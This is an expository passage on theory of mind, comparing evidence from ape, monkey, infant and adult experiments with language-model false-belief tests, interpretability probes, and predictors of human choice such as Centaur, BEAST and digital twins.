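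*A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) tested Heyes's explanation with a film in which a green semicircle replaced the man and a grey triangle replaced the gorilla. The apes showed no significant tendency to look at the correct box first, and the researchers concluded that Heyes's explanation was insufficient. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Of the apes that looked at either box, 14 of 22 looked at the correct one first, which is not very different from 17 of 22 in the original study. A significant result in one study and a non-significant result in another don't show that the two results differ. Better evidence against Heyes's explanation is that only about half the apes looked at either box, compared with nearly three quarters in the original, though they may just have found the shapes less interesting.

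In their reply to Heyes, *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes*, Kano and colleagues add that apes in an earlier experiment expected a human hand, but not a mechanical claw, to follow an object to its new position. They also cite *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), a study in which apes had to act instead of just looking. Heyes's explanation isn't refuted, but it would need a different cue for each of these experiments, so it now looks less likely than the rule about where agents last saw things.

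### The goggles test

In 1998, Heyes herself had proposed a way to test such rules, developing an idea from a 1975 dissertation. The subject tries on unfamiliar goggles and learns whether they are see-through or opaque, which nobody can tell from the outside. The subject then watches someone else wear them. Subjects who tried the see-through kind and subjects who tried the opaque kind watch the same scene, so a rule based only on what is visible in that scene leads to the same prediction for both. If their predictions differ, it must be because of what they learned from wearing the goggles.

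In 2011, Atsushi Senju and his colleagues gave 18-month-olds this test with blindfolds. Only infants who had worn an opaque blindfold acted as though a blindfolded woman had not seen an object being removed. Chimpanzees failed versions in which they had to beg from a person in a visor or follow her gaze. They passed when they had to steal food from a competitor without being seen, a task closer to what chimpanzees care about.

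Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles test with the false-belief films. They showed 47 apes a wheeled screen covered in white cloth. For 23 apes the cloth was opaque, and for the other 24 it was a mesh they could see through from close up. The two cloths looked the same from a distance. An experimenter spent about five minutes moving food and other objects beside and behind the screen, using the same movements for both groups.

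Later, all the apes watched the same film. The man sees the gorilla hide an object in one box, then scuttles behind the screen, with his legs still showing. The gorilla moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes out and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. The researchers scored each ape's looking by

*score* = (*time on target* − *time on other box*) / (*time on target* + *time on other box*)

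where the target is the box in which the man last saw the object. A score of 0 means no preference.

Only 30 apes looked at the boxes. The 13 who knew the screen as opaque preferred the target (p = 0.019), the 17 who knew it as see-through had no significant preference (p = 0.42), and the groups differed significantly (p = 0.033). Both groups had watched the object's movements equally closely, so distraction by the screen doesn't explain the difference. However, the groups did not differ significantly in where they looked first (p = 0.46), the main measure in 2016. If the two measures count as two chances to find an effect, the usual correction requires a p-value below 0.025, so the difference in looking time is no longer significant. Kano and colleagues reply that total looking time has also given more consistent results in studies of people. The experiment's logic is excellent, but its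 result badly needs repeating with more apes.

Results from other species are mixed. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016), ravens that had used a peephole guarded their hidden food when they heard another raven and the peephole was open, but not when the peephole was closed. No other raven was in sight, so they had no gaze to follow. In a similar test, reported in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* (2024), dogs did not use their experience with a barrier to infer what others could see.

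### Whether any experiment could settle it

The goggles test doesn't rule out behaviour rules either. Kano and colleagues concede that an ape might have learned from its own experience whether the screen blocks lines of sight, and then applied the rule that agents search in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight. Povinelli, looking back on *Folk Physics for Apes* after twenty years, is much less hopeful than before that experiments can reveal higher-order thinking in animals.

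Lurz tried to improve on earlier tests with an experiment about appearances. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee both learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake. The subordinate also learns, using other objects, that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. The experiment tests whether she expects the dominant chimpanzee to ignore a real banana behind the red screen, where it would look orange. Under the line-of-gaze rule, she should expect him to take it, because he has a clear line of gaze to it.

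Buckner shows that Lurz's own recipe still works here. The chimpanzee may have noticed that a yellow thing behind the red screen at first prompts the same actions as an orange thing in the open. She may therefore expect the other chimpanzee to treat the banana as he treats orange ones. No further control can rule this out, because anyone who experiences how a screen changes the way things look also experiences how it changes what she is inclined to do with them.

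Buckner concludes that better experiments won't end the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what it takes to represent something. We recognise cows by how they look, sound and smell. A horse disguised to match a cow in all three ways would fool us, so our concept tracks these signs more reliably than it tracks cows, and by the sceptics' reasoning nobody ever thinks about cows. Under Buckner's own criterion, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, an animal represents what others see, and not merely the signs of it, if it can learn new signs and combine them with the old, and if it learns these particular signs because they indicate seeing.

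This seems the right kind of criterion, because it can be tested and some animals could fail it. If Kano and colleagues' result holds up, their apes learned a new sign in a few minutes and applied it to a man, though they had never watched anybody use such a screen. The sceptic's rule now includes an intermediate state that determines what the ape expects. Many cues can set this state, including the ape's own experience. We would seem to lose little by calling it "seeing".

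It is harder to justify calling the apes' other achievement "believing". Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind would be enough to pass all these tests, and Kano and colleagues agree that the next step is to test apes on mistakes about what an object is, rather than where it is. It is unclear whether apes ever try to change what someone believes. According to National Geographic's *Can bonobos use their imagination?*, Krupenye's team found in 2025 that bonobos could tell when a person didn't know where something was, and used this knowledge when pointing out hidden treats. Luke Townrow, one of the researchers, told ScienceAlert that the apes were trying to change their partner's behaviour, but that it was an open question whether they also aimed to change the partner's mind.

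### Monkeys that make no prediction

If the rule that agents search where they last saw things is so simple, we might expect monkeys to have learned it. Royka, Horschler and colleagues tested this with free-ranging rhesus monkeys on Cayo Santiago in *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*. The test relied on monkeys' tendency, shared with infants, to look longer at events they don't expect.

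In earlier experiments, monkeys saw a man watch an apple move from one box to another. A flap then blocked his view while the apple moved back. The monkeys looked equally long whether he then reached for the box where he had last seen the apple or the box that now held it. They might have thought both reaches were possible, or they might have had no idea what he would do. Royka and colleagues therefore added a third box, walled off from the others, that never held the apple. A monkey that expected the man to reach for one of the other two boxes should be surprised if he reached for this one.

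In their first study, 148 monkeys showed no such surprise. But the man had been staring at the irrelevant box while his view of the others was blocked, which may have made it seem interesting to him. In a second study, with 121 monkeys, he first saw that the box was empty, and the monkeys still weren't surprised when he reached into it. A third study, with 150 monkeys, was a control in which the man saw everything. This time the monkeys did look longer when he reached into the irrelevant box, so the stage and the three boxes had not simply confused them. (Wild monkeys are difficult participants. In the second study the researchers had to leave out 154 others, mostly because they stopped paying attention, wandered off or had taken part before.)

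Royka and colleagues think that once something changes without the man's knowledge, the monkeys may lose track of what he knew and make no prediction at all. If so, they lack the behaviour rule as well as the ability to attribute beliefs, since either would have led them to expect a reach towards the box where he last saw the apple. This makes the apes' success slightly more impressive, because living among others is evidently not enough for an animal to acquire the rule. But the comparison is rough, because the apes' task measured where they looked in advance, and when Hayashi and colleagues used that measure with macaques in 2020, the monkeys also seemed to anticipate actions based on false beliefs. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) nevertheless describes macaques as not seeming to reason about false beliefs.

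### The infant experiments that did not repeat

The methods in these animal studies come from research on infants. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) divides false-belief tests into classic tests, which ask the child a question; tests that call for an action, such as fetching an object; and "implicit" tests, which only record where the child looks. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a mistaken adult searched in the right place. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked in advance at the place where a mistaken person would search. If these results are sound, children understand something about false beliefs years before they can correctly answer the question about Sally.

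The infant findings have not held up well. Royka and colleagues list several later studies, some of them direct replications with larger samples, in which infants neither anticipated what a mistaken person would do nor looked longer when she acted against her false belief. Southgate's experiment, like the later one with apes, had two versions. In the first, the person sees the object move before it disappears, and in the second she misses the move. Kano and colleagues report that attempts to repeat the experiment with infants and adults have mostly succeeded with the first version and failed with the second. In some of these attempts, participants who saw the second version looked at the wrong place more often than chance would predict.

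People would produce this pattern if they simply looked at the last place the object was, without predicting what the woman they were watching would do. They would seem to understand her belief when she saw the move, because she also thinks the object is there, and to misunderstand it when she missed the move. This habit can't explain the apes' result in 2019, because all of them saw a film in which the man misses the move.

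Baillargeon, Southgate and David Buttelmann have replied that the replications differed from the original in important ways, and that infants must be absorbed in what the person is doing for their gaze to show what they expect. Both points are reasonable, and a gorilla suit probably does hold attention. But an effect that appears only under exactly the right conditions is weak support for the claim that infants routinely attribute beliefs.

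### Adults do it too

Adults have the concept of belief, but they don't always use it. Johnson and Rips (2014), in *Predicting Behavior from the World*, told people about characters such as Jill, who wants her hair to smell of apples and is choosing between three shampoos with a 70%, 50% and 30% chance of working. Some participants read that Jill knew these chances, and others that she wrongly thought all three shampoos had a 70% chance. In the second story, participants thought her choice needed less explanation if she happened to pick the best shampoo, even though someone who considers only Jill's beliefs should find every choice equally unsurprising.

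In another experiment, participants predicted what characters would choose. Even when the characters had no information about the options, participants thought them more likely to pick the best option than the middle one. They rated the middle and worst options about equally likely, unless the worst option was to do nothing. Johnson and Rips infer that people sometimes predict behaviour without considering the other person's mind, by assuming that agents do whatever would work best.

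Participants might instead have attributed some of their own knowledge to Jill, as in the curse of knowledge. Johnson and Rips reject this because it should also have made the middle option seem likelier than the worst. That doesn't quite follow, because the gap between best and middle was already much larger than the gap between middle and worst for knowledgeable characters. A weak curse of knowledge would shrink both gaps, and with 47 people judging the ignorant characters, the smaller one could easily be too small to detect. Either way, these adults based their predictions partly on facts that the story had just told them the character didn't know. They did take her ignorance into account, since they favoured the best option far more strongly for characters who knew which it was.

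This weakens an assumption behind much of the debate about animals, that a creature either attributes beliefs or follows rules. If chimpanzees reasoned like Johnson and Rips's participants, an experimenter might well conclude that they had no concept of ignorance.

### Language models and the altered stories

Engineers can build a machine that predicts behaviour using rules alone, so such a predictor need not be hypothetical. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) trained a neural network on overhead pictures of a small robot and had it draw where the robot would go. The robot was programmed to go to a green circle, but in one condition it did so only if no obstacle stood on a straight line between them. The network had no built-in notion of goals, obstacles or sight, yet its predictions succeeded 98.5% of the time across four kinds of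 behaviour. To an outside observer, the network would seem to know what the robot could see. But the robot had no camera and its program only calculated line of sight, so the behaviour rule a sceptic would propose correctly describes how the robot worked.

The logical problem is worse for language models than for chimpanzees, because the models' training data contains many descriptions of the Sally-Anne task, along with discussions of the correct answer. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that recent models could solve false-belief tasks. For the version he published in 2024, he wrote 40 new tasks and counted a task as solved only if the model also got several control stories right, including ones in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

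Tomer Ullman responded in 2023 by making small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one of the originals, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model correctly answers that she thinks it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that she would think it was full of chocolate. This is close to a verbal version of a goggles test, since the correct answer depends on whether someone can see through a surface. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people and found that it was at least as good as they were at understanding false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognising when a character had said something tactless.

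The models that failed on the transparent-bag stories are several generations old. Their failure shows that those particular models relied on a shallow rule, but not that language models in general must. If newer models succeed on the same stories, that would prove little, since developers may have trained them on those stories.

### Knowing what Mary thinks and predicting what she does

*Applying theory of mind* (Gu, 2024) describes SimpleToM, a dataset that tests the ability to infer what someone knows separately from the ability to use that inference to predict or judge their behaviour. Most of these tests combine the two. Each story is about two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether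 paying would be reasonable.

Most of the models answered the question about Mary's knowledge correctly. But GPT-4o correctly predicted what the characters would do only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable only 15.3% of the time. The second score is too low to be the result of guessing. The model was apparently judging Mary by the mould, which she couldn't see, much as a three-year-old expects Sally to look where the marble actually is. Even o1-preview, which wrote about 600 tokens of reasoning before each judgement of reasonableness, got only 59.5% of them right.

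Most of these errors disappeared when Gu's team prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step and reminded it of its earlier answer about what the character knew. It then scored 93.5% on behaviour and 94.7% on judgement. So the model could work out what Mary knew and use that information, but often didn't use it unprompted. Adults in the director task have a similar problem when they reach for a candle they know the director can't see. The reminder may also have clarified the question, since "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Is buying mouldy crisps a good idea?"

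The models tested in SimpleToM could state what a character knew and still make the wrong prediction, while an animal following a behaviour rule can predict correctly without representing a belief. If theory of mind requires using a representation of someone's mind to make the prediction, correct answers about Mary's knowledge are not enough to show it. The scores apply only to models of 2024, and those of late 2026 are far more capable, so 15.3% is not evidence of a limit on what they can do. Even a perfect score would not show how a model reached its answers, so some researchers prefer interactive tests, such as having a model try to persuade someone.

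### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers can record and change everything that happens inside a language model, which they cannot do with a chimpanzee. This offers a way round the logical problem. Penn and Povinelli define mindreading as producing and using an internal variable that varies reliably with another agent's cognitive state. Researchers can look for such a variable inside a model, whereas in an animal they have to infer it from behaviour.

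In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues gave open models short stories in which a character either did or didn't notice some change, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. The probes could predict from this activity what was true according to the character, and separately what was true according to an all-knowing narrator. Because a network can contain information that it never uses, the researchers also pushed the activity in the directions that the probes had found. This changed the models' answers about belief, and the effect extended to related tasks that required a different pattern of inference.

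In 2025 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the steps in more detail in a 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and may or may not see what the other does. The model gives each drink internal tags that record its character and container. To answer a question about what a character believes, the model uses these tags to find the matching drink. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model uses a further tag to add the second character's actions to the first character's beliefs. The researchers tested this account by copying tags from one story into another, and the model's answers changed as they had predicted.

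This is much better evidence than any score on a false-belief test. If a model only used a rule linking the words of a story to an answer, it would contain nothing that researchers could move from one story to another to change what a character seems to believe. But the stories were short and simple, and the stored record only links a character, an object and the object's state, which is not much more than what Butterfill and Apperly call registration. To find out whether a model represents beliefs in a fuller sense, researchers could examine what happens inside it when it reads about a character who greets a masked man without realising that he is her dentist.

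## Predicting human choices from data alone

A researcher can try to predict what people will do without settling whether a model represents their beliefs. She can fit a large statistical model to records of what many people did, then check how well it predicts what someone new will do. Psychologists have done this with millions of choices and compared the results with those of models that specify what people believe and want.

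### How a black-box predictor works

Suppose a rail company wants to predict what commuters like Omar do when it cancels their train, and it has records of 1,000 stranded commuters. Its analysts fit a statistical model to 900 of the records, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probabilities to what those commuters did. They then test it on the other 100, so it can't succeed by memorising the records.

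The usual score is the average negative log-likelihood:

score = average of −ln(*probability the model gave to what the person did*)

A lower log loss means better predictions. With two options, a predictor that always gives each a probability of 50% scores 0.69. If 70% of commuters take the bus and the rest wait for the next train, a model that has learned only these percentages scores 0.61.

Suppose that every cancellation in the records happened in summer. In January, snow blocks a hill on the bus route, and only 20% of stranded commuters try the bus. The model still predicts 70% and scores 1.03, which is worse than guessing. This is an example of distribution shift. Testing the model on the other 100 commuters did not reveal the problem, because they had been stranded in summer too. Ruth knows that people want to get home and can see the snow, so she would expect fewer of them to wait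 for a bus. The model could have learned to expect this too, but only from records that included snow or something like it.

### Centaur

The best-known predictor of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They turned 160 psychology experiments into text, covering about 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions, what one participant saw, what they chose and what happened next. The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, training it further on these transcripts to predict only the participants' responses.

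They compared Centaur with 14 specialised models, several of which are simple mental-state models. For example, in a "bandit" experiment participants choose repeatedly between slot machines without knowing how often each one pays. A standard model of this task keeps a number *V* for how much the participant expects each machine to pay, and updates it after each reward *r*:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

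The participant then chooses using the noisy rationality formula. If α = 0.5, β = 2.5 and both machines start with a *V* of 0.5, a win of 1 on the left machine raises its *V* to 0.75 and the participant's probability of choosing it again from 50% to 65%.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments, and then on three new experiments. The first was a game in which participants travel in search of treasure, with magic carpets in place of the spaceships in the training version. The second added a third slot machine to a task that had two in training. The third used reasoning questions based on a law school admission test, although the training data included no experiments on logical reasoning.

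| Test (lower scores are better) | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 64% (a score of 0.44), compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also did better than Llama in six further experiments, including ones on moral decisions and economic games.

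Some of these wins are less impressive than they look. The researchers gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for all participants, although psychologists usually fit such models to each person, whereas Centaur could adapt to a participant's earlier choices. With three slot machines, giving each option equal probability scores 1.10, so the specialised model's parameters from the two-machine task were almost no use in the new one. Law school admission questions normally have five possible answers. If these did too, giving each answer equal probability would have scored about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

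### Whether Centaur uses the task

Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University suspected that Centaur relied on superficial patterns in people's responses, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), they altered the text of the four tasks on which it had done best. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". When they removed everything except the choices, it still did better than the specialised models on two of the four. On every task, however, Centaur did best with the original instructions.

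Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions. The false instruction is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict what the participant will do. The transcript showed someone who had apparently been told to press J but kept pressing other keys, so a sensible observer would stop expecting them to obey. Even with the instructions removed, the transcript still described every trial, and a reader could often work out the task from that.

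The success with only a list of choices is harder to explain away. Xie and Zhu had found something similar in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. In some experiments Centaur beat the specialised models without any description of the task, while in others it did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices.

Each of these studies covered only four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger test on models they had trained in the same way as Centaur. They removed parts of the text from 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of that advantage. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points",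 the models did worse than guessing. They did even worse when given only the choices.

This is good evidence that such models normally use what the participants saw and what they were told about the results. But the models had never been trained on such stripped-down text, and this distribution shift may account for part of the drop. The test therefore doesn't show that a list of choices contains too little information to predict the next one.

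The same study found that this training transferred much less well to unfamiliar experiments than to new participants in familiar ones. All 14 of Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning in the familiar experiments, but only three did in the 18 unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting a person and behaving like one

Predicting someone's next choice from all their earlier ones is easier than producing a realistic series of choices. Suppose a participant presses the left button 50 times and then the right button 50 times. The rule "she will do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But a simulated participant who follows this rule will press the left button forever.

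Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur sometimes behaved rather like this. They ran it on its own in a task where the better of two slot machines became the worse one halfway through. In some runs Centaur never switched. Llama without fine-tuning predicted choices less accurately but switched more convincingly. In a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people did, and a specialised model both predicted people better and behaved more like them. (In the slot-machine task, the standard of comparison was data from a simple learning model, not from people.)

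The two teams disagree about another slot-machine task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, running on its own, scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of choices left did not affect Centaur's behaviour the way it affects people's.

### Prediction and explanation

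In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argue that Centaur's developers didn't test it severely on the effects that matter most to psychological theories, and that nothing in the model corresponds to basic human limitations. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news article from *Science*, describes two of their tests. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and it could be made to respond in a millisecond. Bowers also argues that even perfect predictions would not explain anything, since a digital clock and an analogue one can show the same time although they work in completely different ways.

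The digits are a problem for prediction as well as explanation. If Centaur doesn't represent the limits of human memory, it will mispredict people in new experiments where those limits matter.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory of the mind should rule out some kinds of behaviour. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but researchers could have trained Centaur on invented data showing the opposite. This is a fair criticism of the method, but not of the finished model, which fits human patterns better than others. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. Human players had also found the agent harder to predict.

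Centaur's makers have not answered these critics point by point. For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings but received no response before publication. They have since reported, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), that fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions on new tasks from a much larger collection of experiments. The average improvement was 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10, so the training transfers to some extent.

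Their original paper also shows how a black-box predictor can help people find an explanation. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and break ties using the most reliable expert's opinion. On the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7, much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

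They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that used a weighted average of the two considerations scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone could understand it.

This answers part of Bowers's objection. Centaur showed that there was something left to explain and where to look, although it did not explain the choices itself. A psychologist who had only the first rule might have dismissed the remaining errors as noise. Explanation without prediction isn't worth much either. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations and the Potential Benefit*, ask what anyone can learn from a deep understanding of models that consistently predict badly.

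### Theory and data in risky choice

Erev and colleagues have in mind prospect theory, the leading psychological account of choices between gambles. In this theory, people weigh each gamble's possible gains and losses, but care more about losses than gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. In 2015 researchers held a competition to predict such choices. All the most successful entries relied on the assumptions of a model called BEAST rather than those of prospect theory. In BEAST, people doubt the stated odds and act as if recalling how similar gambles turned out before.

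BEAST simulates 4,000 people who differ in how they do this. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, each simulated person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

(*difference in expected value*) + (*difference in average imagined outcome*) + *noise* > 0

Suppose the choice is between £8 for certain and a 10% chance of £100. The gamble is worth £10 on average, so the first term favours it by £2. But someone who imagines playing it three times will see no win in 73% of cases. The second term then favours the certain £8 by £8, and, ignoring noise, she takes the safe option. BEAST therefore predicts that many people will turn down the gamble, even though they want more money and know the odds. (The full model also includes less faithful ways of imagining outcomes.)

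In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues tried to learn the rules of risky choice from data. They collected people's choices in about 13,000 problems and trained neural networks on them, constraining some with assumptions from existing theories and leaving others more flexible. The constrained networks predicted better with little data, but a flexible network overtook them once there was enough. Akaike's theorem would lead us to expect this trade-off, since a flexible model has more to estimate. The flexible network also captured regularities missing from all 21 existing theories. In particular, how people valued an outcome depended on the other outcomes on offer.

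Researchers can also combine theory with machine learning, and the theory can help even when there is plenty of data. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), Ori Plonsky and colleagues gave BEAST's predictions to a learning algorithm as an input, and the algorithm learned when to correct them. The resulting model, BEAST-GB, won a second competition in 2018. It later predicted choices in Peterson's large dataset better than neural networks trained on the same data, and it also did well in experimental settings it was not trained on.

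A theory helps less when the task changes in a way the theory doesn't cover. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) used gambles described in words, with no exact numbers. Fine-tuned language models predicted people's choices better than hybrids that included BEAST. Wording that makes a gamble sound attractive affects people's choices, and BEAST doesn't account for it.

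Different groups of people can respond differently to the same kind of gamble. In their study of dataset bias, Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that networks trained on Peterson's online participants did not predict laboratory participants' choices well, and vice versa. When one gamble was clearly better whatever a person's attitude to risk, the online participants chose it less consistently than the laboratory participants did. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants' decisions were simply noisier. When they added a model of this noise to a network trained on laboratory data, the network predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them, and recovered much of the accuracy lost between the two groups.

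### When predictions reverse

A more common method is to have a language model turn a text into a list of numbers, then fit a formula linking those numbers to people's responses. Earlier researchers used it to predict from written descriptions how severe people would judge diseases to be, and the predictions correlated at 0.725 with people's ratings. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) reanalysed this and other studies in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*. When they tested the method on outcomes outside the range it had learned from, its predictions could be very wrong and sometimes reversed the true relationship.

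They illustrate the problem with an imaginary sleep experiment in which rested people score 90% on a test, moderately tired people 75% and very tired people 50%. A predictor trained on the two extremes can do well on moderately tired people by predicting a score in between. But one trained only on rested and moderately tired people may predict about 75% for very tired people, because "moderately tired" is the most similar description in its data. Anyone with the simple theory that tiredness lowers scores would at least predict a lower score than that.

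Researchers usually test such predictors on randomly selected cases, most of which fall between cases in the training data, so they don't notice the failure. An accidental pattern in the training data can do more harm. Schlegelmilch and Dome suggest that a health service might describe severe diseases in milder language to avoid alarming patients. A predictor could then learn that mild language means a severe disease, and judge severity backwards when anyone else writes the descriptions.

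Their results are about simple formulas fitted to a language model's output, not about Centaur. Oh and Gobet note that nobody has yet tested whether models like Centaur can predict outcomes more extreme than those in their training data.

### Digital twins

Most of these models predict what people in general will do. A "digital twin" is a language model meant to answer as one particular person would, using information about that person. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model's answers to a large social survey matched the participants' answers 85% as often as the participants' own answers matched when they retook the survey two weeks later. Twins given only basic facts such as age, sex and race reached 71% on the same measure, so on many questions people's answers are easy to guess without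 knowing much about them.

In a harder test reported in 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins from extensive earlier survey data and compared them with the real people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2. The detailed data helped show how people differed from one another but hardly improved predictions of their exact answers.

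Personal information seems to help even less in laboratory tasks. Binz and colleagues (2026) gave language models details such as participants' age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, but these had almost no effect on predictions of individual choices. The models could already see what each participant had done earlier in the session, which may have left little for these details to add. They also found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. One likely reason is that this training rewards correct answers, while people often give wrong ones.

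A more recent model, Chiron, uses a description of the person's psychology. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained it both to predict people's responses and to estimate 109 psychological characteristics, such as anxiety, values and conscientiousness, from what they had written or answered before. Its accuracy in predicting individuals averaged 0.504 across 29 areas, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose language models. Those models were not trained on the same data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the psychological characteristics contributed. The characteristics are also mostly lasting traits and attitudes, so they might help predict whether Omar will be annoyed about his train, but not whether he knows about the coach.

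### When the person is hard to predict

A prediction may be wrong because the predictor did poorly or because nobody could have done better with the same information. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported an attempt to find out which was true of predictions about people's lives. Their Fragile Families Challenge used data from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. They gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

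The organisers kept some of the outcomes secret and scored each entry on them by

*R*² = 1 − (*sum of squared errors*) / (*sum of squared errors from always guessing the average*)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. The teams used very different methods, yet tended to make their largest errors on the same families.

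The shared errors suggest that the methods were not the main problem, but they don't prove that the outcomes were unpredictable. The teams could train on only about half the families, and they had far more variables than families. With millions of families, a flexible method might have found patterns that all the teams missed.

In a follow-up published in 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and divided the expected error into two parts:

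*expected squared error* = *variation among people with identical data* + (*prediction* − *their true average*)²

Suppose that 30% of families with identical records are later evicted. Someone who predicts 50% for each family will have an expected squared error of 0.25, of which 0.04 comes from predicting 50% instead of 30%. A better algorithm or data on more families could remove that part. The other 0.21 will remain as long as the records can't distinguish the families that will be evicted from those that won't.

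Some of this variation came from things the study didn't cover or had measured imprecisely, so better questions might have reduced it. But some of it came from events after the child was nine. A mental-state model would not have helped much with these, because knowing exactly what a mother believed and wanted in a given year doesn't reveal that her employer will close three years later.

Choices in a laboratory depend less on such events, but there may also be a limit to how well they can be predicted. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants in familiar experiments, even though the largest had 23 times as many parameters as the smallest. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the one before. They think the models may be close to the best possible score, with most of the remaining error coming from people's inconsistency, but acknowledge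 that the training method might instead be failing to extract some of the structure in the data.

### Whether a good predictor has learned about minds

To predict people's choices at slot machines, a model has to track something like *V*, the payout a participant expects from each machine. Centaur may well do this. Models trained in the same way lost their advantage when Oh and Gobet hid what participants had won, and Centaur's success with magic carpets shows that it doesn't depend on the words of one story. If an internal quantity rises after a win, falls after a loss and determines which choice the model predicts, it plays much the same role as a belief about the machine.

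Good predictions alone don't establish this. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of the treasure game, without fine-tuning them on it, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, so different mechanisms can evidently produce similar predictions. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't help much either, because it applies to agents that keep doing well across a large set of changes, and Centaur's failure at card sorting suggests that Centaur doesn't.

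Most of these experiments also don't show whether the model represents what the participant thinks. The transcript contains only what the participant saw, so the predictor and the participant have the same information. A model could estimate how good each machine is from the results so far without representing the participant's own estimate. The two estimates would differ only if the model knew something that the participant didn't.

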